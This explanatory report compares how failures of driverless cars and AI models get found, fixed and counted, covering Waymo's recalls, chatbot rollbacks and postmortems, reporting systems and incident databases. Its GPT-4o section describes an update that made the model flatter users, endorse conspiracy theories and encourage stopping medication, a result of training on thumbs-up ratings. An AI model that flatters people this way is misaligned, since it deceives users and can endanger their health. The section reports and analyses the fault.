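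Late reports distort recent figures the most. If a company reports a March crash in September, a count of March crashes made in June will be too low. Counting by report date does not help, because a batch of old crashes reported in September will look like a sudden rise in crashes that month.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, since children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

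In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the problem to software features that stop its cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had not caused the problem before a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

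| Date | Event | Who recorded or prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo puts the August release into wide use | Waymo |
| 22 September 2025 | First known failure; on the same day, a robotaxi drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta | Waymo's field monitoring; a media report |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an inquiry | The media report |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix | Waymo's engineers |
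| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars | Waymo |
| 24 November 2025 | NHTSA asks Waymo whether it plans a recall | The Austin school district, which had documented 19 violations |
| 2 December 2025 | Waymo decides on a recall, which it files on the 10th | Waymo's safety board |
| 12 January 2026 | A robotaxi passes a stopped bus in Austin | Cameras on the bus |
| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB opens an investigation | The Austin school district, which had now documented 23 violations |
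| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into whether the fix was adequate | Incidents identified in its earlier inquiry |

The two accounts of events on 22 September may or may not describe the same incident. Waymo wrote that its car slowed to 5 mph and then moved off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off.

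NHTSA started its inquiry from that single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency reasoned that there had probably been other incidents besides the one reported. Waymo later counted 12 traffic citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. But miles are a poor measure of exposure here, because a car can only fail this way when it meets a stopped school bus. The rate should be calculated per encounter with a stopped bus, but the recall report does not give the number of encounters.

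Waymo's engineers also found the problem through the company's own data. They were investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often, and they identified the cause in October. Waymo's monitoring therefore worked, although the public first learned of the problem from the media.

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, and the school district reported the violations to the police. This made the district an unusually good outside monitor, because the cameras keep recording whether or not journalists are interested. The cameras also affect where violations are recorded. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo's cars may have driven worse in Austin, but the difference could also come from how much they drove in each city and how closely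 they were monitored.

### What happened after the fix

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed that the updates installed by 17 November had meaningfully improved its cars' performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). The Austin school district disagreed. *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* (CBT News) reported another violation on 1 December, and the district recorded more in January.

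NHTSA's recall query RQ26006, dated 6 November 2026, covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It is an investigation of a remedy, not a finding that the remedy failed. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the remedy. The query gives no total and refers only to "a large number of reported incidents" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)).

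Without the total number of incidents and their dates, a majority after the fix does not show that the fix was useless. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA's data run to autumn 2026, the period after the fix includes perhaps 35 weeks of school. Suppose the agency found 40 incidents, 18 before the fix and 22 after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from two a week to about 0.6. Waymo also had more cars on the road in 2026, so the rate per car would have fallen further. Some incidents in the early weeks may also have gone unnoticed, because fewer people were looking for them.

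The majority does show that the violations continued, and some of them may have had a different cause. The NTSB describes the 12 January violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan who advises cars from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers passed the same bus while its stop arms were out.

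The fault in that case was partly human, and the November software could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing the incident. Waymo's recall covered one specific cause, the software classifying the car as blocking a bus, while the school district counted every Waymo that passed a stopped bus, whatever the reason. A company can therefore repair the defect it described without removing the danger the district reports. NHTSA's query is supposed to determine what caused the later incidents.

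Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. This is some evidence of improvement, but citations depend on police issuing them, and schools were closed for the summer for much of that period. A count of the violations the cameras record in the autumn term would be better evidence.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried several times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. After the six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars identify and respond to closures. The seven incidents in the Bay Area on 18 May followed within a month. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and developed the software for the June recall. It told NHTSA in an amended report that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows a car that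 may have entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

After the eight further incidents that autumn, Waymo sent out another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three robotaxis drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

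The next day another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic across all the lanes of a freeway. A driver's video of it spread on social media, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in California, barred Waymo from the state's freeways as of 11 November and announced the order on the 17th. A spokesperson told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department considered the new incidents a recurrence of those in May, despite corrective action since then. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on US 101 and that no car had hit anything. It also restricted freeway trips in its other markets and filed the second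 closed-lane recall on 19 November.

Under the state's order, Waymo has to show that it has taken effective corrective action before its cars can return to the freeways. In a federal recall, by contrast, the company chooses the remedy and reports that it has installed it, and NHTSA has to open a new inquiry if it doubts the result.

The two recurring problems also appear differently in the federal record. The school bus problem led to one recall and a query about the remedy, while the freeway lane problem led to two recalls five months apart. An analyst who counted only recalls would find one school bus fault and two freeway faults, although in both cases Waymo announced a remedy and similar incidents followed.

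### What the number of recalled vehicles measures

When a carmaker recalls vehicles for a bad batch of brake parts, the number recalled indicates how far the bad parts spread. Waymo's driverless cars share their software, so a software fault usually affects every car that runs it. In both the school bus recall and the June freeway recall, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. The June recall covered 3,871 cars, although only thirteen had entered construction zones in the April and May incidents. The number of cars recalled has risen with each new set of recalls, mostly because Waymo has been adding cars.

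| Fault | Date of recall | Vehicles | State of the remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | Already installed |
| Driving into flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | Temporary limits in place, final remedy in development |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | June 2026 | 3,871 | Installation just beginning |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | In development, freeway trips suspended |
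| Moving off against hand signals by police | November 2026 | 4,488 | Already installed |

Adding these numbers together can count the same vehicle more than once. *Waymo Llc Recalls Reported in 2025*, a page on a recall-tracking website, adds up two recalls from that year to get about 4,279 affected vehicles. Since the school bus recall covered Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 3,067, it probably included most of the 1,212 vehicles in the other recall. Adding up the four 2026 recalls in the table would give 16,638 vehicles, from a fleet of about 4,500.

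Sources also give different numbers for the same recall. For June, CBS News wrote "nearly 3,900" and the Los Angeles station ABC7 "almost 4,000", both reasonable roundings of 3,871. For November, The Machine Record, a register of incidents with commercial robots, notes that one report gave 3,871 vehicles, while Rivers gives 4,488. The lower figure matches the June recall, so the reporter probably took it from there.

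NHTSA estimated Waymo's fleet at 2,000 vehicles when it opened the school bus inquiry in October 2025. Less than two months later, Waymo counted 3,067 from its own records. Because the first figure was an estimate, the difference is weak evidence of how fast the fleet grew. NHTSA's recall query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles, fewer than the recall it examines, perhaps because some of the cars had left service.

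The word "recall" also causes confusion. ABC7 corrected *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), which had originally reported that Waymo was taking almost 4,000 cars off the road. The cars had stayed in service on ordinary streets. The story links to the wrong federal document, which is for the flooded-road recall.

### When the fix comes before the recall

A carmaker that recalls a faulty part usually announces the recall and then waits for owners to bring in their cars. With software, the repair can come first. Waymo finished installing the school bus fix on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall 23 days later, so the public notice served only as a record of a completed repair.

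The date of a software recall may therefore fall before, during or after the repair. A chart of recalls by month would put the school bus fault in December 2025, although Waymo had identified its cause in October. The time from recall to remedy, a natural measure of how fast a manufacturer acts, would be negative for this fault.

A company can also repair a fault before it decides whether to tell the public. A week after Waymo installed the school bus fix, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed to ask whether the company had developed a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided to file one eight days later. The company's chronology of the recall does not mention the email, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo would have filed without it. As with medical software, an unknown number of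 fixes may have gone out in ordinary updates without a recall.

Regulators normally track a recall's progress by the share of vehicles that have received the remedy. This is a reasonable measure for a broken part, because replacing the part usually solves the problem. A robotaxi company can reach 100% within days by sending out new software, but that figure doesn't show whether the software works. The cars may still mishandle a school bus or a row of cones in a situation the company didn't test. The remedy may also be a restriction on where the cars can go, which can prevent harm while leaving the faulty software in place. During the flooded-road recall, for example, Waymo limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent solution.

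### Waymo's defence of its recalls

Waymo describes its recalls as a normal part of its work. After the two filings in November 2026, a spokesperson called them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Wilkins. When the company announced the school bus recall a year earlier, it said that high safety standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

A high number of recalls may partly reflect diligence, as with listed makers of medical devices. Waymo owns its cars and collects data from all of them, so it can identify faults that a manufacturer of privately owned cars might never hear about. Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is correct, its fleet could have a recurring problem with construction zones and still be much safer than the traffic around it.

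The company calls these recalls "voluntary", but that means only that NHTSA did not order them. Manufacturers have a legal duty to recall defective vehicles even without an order. The school bus recall also came after a federal inquiry, a school district's complaint and a direct question from the regulator. Even if frequent recalls are a sign of careful monitoring, that does not explain why cars kept entering closed lanes after the June remedy.

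The rate at which Waymo's cars fail when they encounter a stopped school bus or a lane closure, measured before and after each fix, would be better evidence of how careful the company is than the number of recalls, which can't settle the question. Waymo probably has most of the data, since its safety board compared its cars with human drivers around school buses before deciding on the recall. If it published those rates, outsiders could judge whether a remedy had worked, without waiting a year for a recall query.

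## Rollbacks and failure reports for chatbots and other general-purpose models

A company that runs a chatbot can usually fix it without telling anyone, whereas Waymo has to file a recall when it sends out new software to fix a safety defect. The chatbot's model runs on the company's own servers, so a change takes effect with the next message, and laws that require AI developers to report failures cover only some companies and the most serious harms. Most well-documented faults are ones users complained about until the company explained them.

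### What takes the place of a recall

A chatbot's answer depends on more than its model. The provider adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the model reads before the user's message. Other software routes the request to a server, sets how long the model reasons and controls how much of the conversation it can see. Any of these can fail, and the provider can change each one separately.

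| Response | What the provider does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version of the model or a setting | A notice, if the provider chooses to publish one |
| Feature suspension | Switches off one function | The function disappears |
| Added restriction | Blocks certain users, uses or answers | Refusals or changed behaviour, often unexplained |
| Public postmortem | Publishes an account of what failed and why | Causes, dates and sometimes the share of users affected |
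| Silent fix | Repairs the fault without announcing it | Nothing, unless users notice the change |

Silent fixes are hard to document, but a later failure can reveal one. In December 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that on one type of chip a model occasionally dropped the most probable next word at a setting that should make it always pick that word. Anthropic installed a workaround. It described this fix nine months later in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), apparently only because removing the workaround had exposed a deeper fault.

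*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early proposal for planned corrections. It addressed catastrophic dangers that tests before release had missed, and described five ways to limit a model already in use: block particular users, limit how often people can use it, remove a capability or feature, prohibit certain uses, or shut it down. A developer would prepare these measures in advance, monitor the model, apply a correction when necessary, and then repair the model and review what had happened.

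They illustrate the process with an invented case. A company raises the number of requests that customers can send per hour, which makes it practical to run AI agents for long periods. Journalists then discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services. Without those prior approvals, the company might hesitate to restore the limit because doing so would harm customers who depend on the model.

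The proposal works only while the developer controls access, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a company that withdraws a model may lose money, damage its reputation and fall behind competitors that leave theirs running.

Providers have since adopted parts of this approach, mostly for less dramatic faults. They monitor new versions, restore old ones and publish reviews. But the OpenAI and Anthropic postmortems discussed below do not mention the preset thresholds for withdrawing a change that O'Brien and colleagues recommended. In the first, OpenAI had to decide what to do with conflicting evidence.

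### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. In one stage, the model writes replies, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

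OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to win approval should score well on them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and launched the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

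By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It published a statement on its website late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that day that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later in the day, as The Decoder (2025) reported. OpenAI published the longer postmortem on 2 May.

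It is hard to credit any one source with discovering the model's flattery. Testers had noticed something before release but did not identify it as flattery. OpenAI then spent two days monitoring its internal signals and users' feedback, and does not say which was decisive.

The release date is also less certain than OpenAI's account suggests. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) places the update in the third week of April, about a week before the rollback. If some users had the faulty version before the 24th, detection took longer than three days. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no official date to compare with their experience.

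Afterwards, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to add tests for flattery. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the trial results looked good.

### Three faults in Claude

A fault that affects few requests is harder to notice. On 5 August 2025 Anthropic's software began misrouting some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. At first, this affected about 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

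Anthropic introduced two more faults on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other, which the December workaround had been hiding, was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chip was processing together.

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating late that month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the failures.

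The average of 0.8%, or one request in 125, doesn't show how much users' experiences varied. Once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misdirected. On Google's cloud service, fewer than 0.0004% of requests were affected. Two customers could therefore have formed opposite but accurate impressions of the same model.

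The first public description was milder than the postmortem. On 9 September, Anthropic wrote in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that one fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact increasing from 29 August. The figure of 16% appeared in the postmortem on 17 September. An analyst who recorded only the notice would have underestimated the fault. Anthropic also used the notice to thank users for detailed reports that had helped it find the causes.

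Anthropic completed the repairs on 18 September. It said it would use more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought this was the wrong emphasis. He noted the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a particular piece of code gives the right result. Such a check might have caught the compiler fault, though Anthropic found that the fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

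### Claude Code in 2026

Half a year after those promises, Anthropic's tests missed another set of problems. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes weeks of complaints to three changes to its programming products.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default, to answer faster | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Claude lost its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
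| A new instruction told Claude to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April |

The second change contained a programming error. Anthropic had meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, to avoid processing it again. The software instead deleted it at every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews and automatic tests missed the error. Anthropic's staff did not run into it either, partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the error in most sessions.

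The 2025 faults were in the systems that serve the model and the 2026 faults were in the product built on top of it, which may be why the improved tests did not help. Anthropic had tested the instruction in the third change for several weeks and seen no decline. It found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when it later ran a broader set of evaluations. It now plans to run a broad set for every change to the tool's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

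The first change was a deliberate design choice, so it may not count as a failure. Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and the company explained its choice to users in the product. It later called this the wrong trade-off. An analyst could count one failure for the postmortem, three for the changes, or two if deliberate choices are excluded. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Counting complaints by symptom would have given another total.

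### Apple's news summaries

The BBC had an advantage over ordinary users when it complained about Apple, because the false statements carried its name. In December 2024, the week Apple's AI features launched in the UK, an iPhone summary of BBC notifications told some users that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was under arrest for the murder of an insurance executive, and the BBC had not reported that he shot himself. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, noted the error on 14 December and also described a summary that changed a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested".

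The BBC complained that month, but Apple did not respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple first promised an update that would make it clearer when AI had written a summary. This would not have fixed the errors, and readers would have had to spot them themselves. Media organisations objected, and by 16 January Apple had decided to switch off the summaries for news.

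Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false alerts under the BBC logo. One stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before he had played it, and the other stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Silicon Republic reported that Apple planned to bring the summaries back in italic text, with a warning about errors and an option to turn summaries off for individual apps.

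Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple could not fix the problem overnight by replacing a model on its own servers, as OpenAI had, and had to distribute a software update instead. Phones whose owners did not install the update could have gone on producing false headlines. Each summary also appeared on somebody's private screen, so outsiders could count only the errors that people photographed and shared.

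### Who noticed first

The table puts the four cases side by side. Some dates are approximate because the companies did not give exact ones.

| | GPT-4o | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 | Apple news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the change or feature | 24 April 2025 | 5 August (first fault) | 4 March (first change) | December 2024 in the UK |
| First known failure | Late April | Early August | March | By 14 December |
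| Detection | 27 April at the latest | Late August | During March | By 14 December |
| Notice from the company | 29 April at the latest | 9 September at the latest | 23 April | January 2025 |
| Remedy | About 29 April | 18 September | 20 April | Software update due soon after 17 January |
| Main finder | Users, after partial warnings from testers | Users | Users | The BBC |

The GPT-4o fault was easy to see and affected ChatGPT's users generally, and OpenAI could restore a working earlier version. Anthropic needed longer because its faults overlapped and produced contradictory complaints. Apple knew about its fault from the BBC's complaint but took about a month to decide on a suspension, so better detection would have made little difference there.

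Outsiders played a leading part in all four cases. However, the sample over-represents faults that monitoring missed, because if monitoring finds a fault within minutes, few users complain and the company has little reason to publish a postmortem. The pattern therefore does not show that companies rarely catch their own faults.

A larger collection has the same weakness. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented incidents from sources such as court documents, regulators' files, company postmortems and the press. Bajaj called 19 of them (53%) silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

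Five of the 19 silent incidents were failures of the evaluation system itself, a class that Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that class, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent. Bajaj assigned the labels herself. A second engineer checked a sample of 20 and agreed on the type of failure in every case, but did not check whether the failures were silent. The collection also includes the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which dates from 1999 and is not AI in the usual sense.

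Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the silent share would run from roughly 37% to 68%. They are not a random sample, and they may overstate the silent share because faults that an alert catches early seldom reach a court, or understate it because silent faults that nobody has discovered are missing. The analysis of cloud services mentioned in the first section found that people reported a lower share of incidents, 38.3%, perhaps because it covered more routine faults.

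Bajaj found no silent failures among four infrastructure incidents and expects ordinary error alerts to catch such incidents quickly. Anthropic's 2025 faults are a clear exception, because the misdirected requests still produced answers. A monitor that checked only whether the servers were responding would have detected no problem.

### What outside testing finds

Some wrong answers never lead to an alert or a complaint. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot may not discover the error until it is too late to register, and may never tell the provider.

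Outside testers can look for such errors by asking a chatbot questions whose answers they already know. Suppose they ask one chatbot 200 questions about voting logistics, and 20 of its answers are wrong or outdated.

Such a test reports the total number of answers checked, which corrections don't, as the *Lancet* audit did for references it checked for fabrication. If 100,000 people asked similar questions and the chatbot failed at the same rate, 10,000 of them would receive a wrong or outdated answer, yet there could be no public corrections. If the provider later announced that it had improved its election answers, a database might record one correction for all 10,000 failures.

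A chatbot's failure rate in a test can differ from its rate in use, because the test questions may be harder or easier than those voters ask. The result can also depend on how testers access the model. The 2026 faults in Claude Code did not affect Anthropic's API, so a test run through the API would have missed them. Repeating the same questions every month would show whether a chatbot had improved, even if its provider announced nothing.

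These tests can find only the problems testers think to ask about. A test of election answers, for example, would not have revealed that Claude Code lost its reasoning after an idle hour. Users can report unexpected problems, but their reports currently go mostly to the companies, through thumbs-down buttons or commands such as "/feedback" in Claude Code. Outsiders do not see how many reports arrive or what they concern.

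### Sending one report to several organisations

People who find a flaw in an AI model often do not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Their forms had 7 to 53 questions and used different categories, so a researcher who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several forms. There was little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

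FLARE-AI is an open-source form that tries to solve this problem. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even holding the evidence may be a crime.
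2. The form asks further questions that depend on those answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.
3. The software turns the answers into a file that other organisations' computers can process.
4. The reporter downloads the file or sends it to developers, security agencies and incident databases of their choice.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the customer reaches it, but most existing report forms collect only the model's name. Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 was common in Claude Code and almost absent on Google's service, so reports that showed how each person reached Claude could have narrowed the search.

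Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers use real flaws to test early versions of their reporting system. They have no data yet on whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. A developer that receives a report can still ignore it, and attackers might try to obtain reports of unfixed flaws.

Making reports easier to distribute also makes double counting more likely, since one report might enter several databases under different numbers. FLARE-AI does not keep a central store of reports, which protects reporters' privacy but means it cannot supply a total. A shared identifier that stayed with each report would help analysts remove duplicates.

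### Finding patterns in many reports

A single bad answer rarely shows that a system has a general problem. Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular system report their experiences and an administrator looks for patterns over time. The administrator also decides what result will lead to action, such as a rollback, a warning to users or a legal complaint.

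One model for reporting AI failures is the US system for reporting side effects from vaccines. Doctors had noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the combined reports showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men. A hospital could similarly collect doctors' reports about software that writes up consultations and learn that it tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule.

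Combining complaints over several days can reveal a fault that is hard to detect from one day's total. Suppose a chatbot normally gets 500 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of about 22 due to chance. A new fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes each of them ten times as likely to lead to a complaint. The expected daily total rises to 536, which could easily be chance. Over a week, the fault adds about 252 complaints to the usual 3,500. That increase is more than four times the weekly standard deviation of about 59, so it is very unlikely to be chance. If the fault spread to 16% of requests, daily complaints would rise to about 1,220, and anyone watching the total would notice at once.

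Real complaints vary more than this, because a news story or popular post can prompt thousands of people to report the same thing. Dai and colleagues warn that organised campaigns may flood a reporting system, and that people may fail to report problems because they don't know the system exists or find it too much trouble. Some groups may also report more readily than others. The administrator should therefore investigate a rise in complaints, but needs other evidence before concluding that the model has become worse.

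Social media already brings some AI failures to public attention, but it favours those that make entertaining posts. Dai and colleagues think OpenAI acted quickly on the April update to GPT-4o partly because so many people shared funny or shocking examples on Twitter. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT, but their accounts led to no comparable public correction. That problem was also harder to fix, since many cases had begun before the update and rolling it back would not have ended them.

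Who runs a reporting system affects what happens after someone finds a pattern. A provider can check its logs and fix the fault, but it can also keep the finding to itself, while an independent organisation can publish the finding but cannot change the system. When the non-profit Mozilla used volunteers' reports to study YouTube's recommendations, YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Independent projects tend to depend on grants, and some have closed when their funding ran out or their organisers moved on. Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in wide use that meets their full definition.

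## How well public incident databases track real failures

Several public databases collect reports of AI failures, mostly from news stories. Sophia Abraham and colleagues compared one of these databases with collision reports that companies had to file by law, and found little correlation between the two. The databases are more useful as collections of examples, particularly for people who design tests, than as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, though people often cite their totals that way.

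### How the main collections work

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public reports, mostly news | News articles that software finds | Public reports, mostly news | 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and the press |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Actual harm ("incident") or plausible future harm ("hazard") | Incidents and controversies over AI, algorithms or automation | Failures and demonstrated weaknesses of AI agents |
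| Who checks entries | Human editors | Language models | AIAAIC, against its own user guide | One curator, then a second reviewer |
| Size | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,478 entries | 487 records |
| Can one entry stand for many harms? | Yes | Yes, and one event can also become several entries | Yes, since a controversy can affect many people | Yes |

The first two database sizes come from Mengesha and colleagues, who used both databases in 2026. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, combined the 1,478 AIAAIC entries with 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 7,027 from the OECD monitor, for a total of 9,705. The researchers did not remove duplicates across the collections, so a well-known failure could appear three times.

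The AI Incident Database stores each source document as a report and each event as an incident, and several reports can support one incident. Anyone can submit a report. In their *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to consider whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. Editors record what the sources allege without ruling on whether every claim is true.

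A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. Editors also normally exclude downtime, degraded performance and ordinary inconvenience. The 2025 faults that made some of Claude's answers worse would probably not qualify unless someone documented a serious consequence.

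In the AI Incident Database, a weakness that has not yet caused an event is an "issue" rather than an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported that a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue two years after the database's public launch.

The OECD monitor relies on software at almost every step. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. One language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Finally, a model compares the event with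 the ten most similar existing entries to determine whether to merge it with any of them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles its incident database draws on. Its description gives the rate of new entries as around 10 a day in one part and 30 in another. The OECD adopted the current method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so trends that span that date may partly reflect the change of method.

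AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that AIAAIC, like the AI Incident Database, draws mainly on news and trade media. Anyone can fill in its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, in which AIAAIC expresses particular interest in demonstrable harm and in controversies over secrecy.

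AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, as quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). A failure that stays private therefore does not count, however serious. The repository also covers broader issues, such as job losses and misleading marketing, which may not involve a system failure. It held 1,009 incidents and 411 such issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

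### What one entry stands for

The databases group reports of the same event differently. In the AI Incident Database, a later lawsuit, recall or regulator's notice is normally added to the original incident as another report. The OECD monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Waymo's freeway fault has one entry in the AI Incident Database, but it made news at the suspension in May 2026 and again at the recall in June, so the monitor could have created two. The monitor compares new events with existing entries, which should prevent some of this double counting, but Mengesha and colleagues found single incidents spread over several of the monitor's entries.

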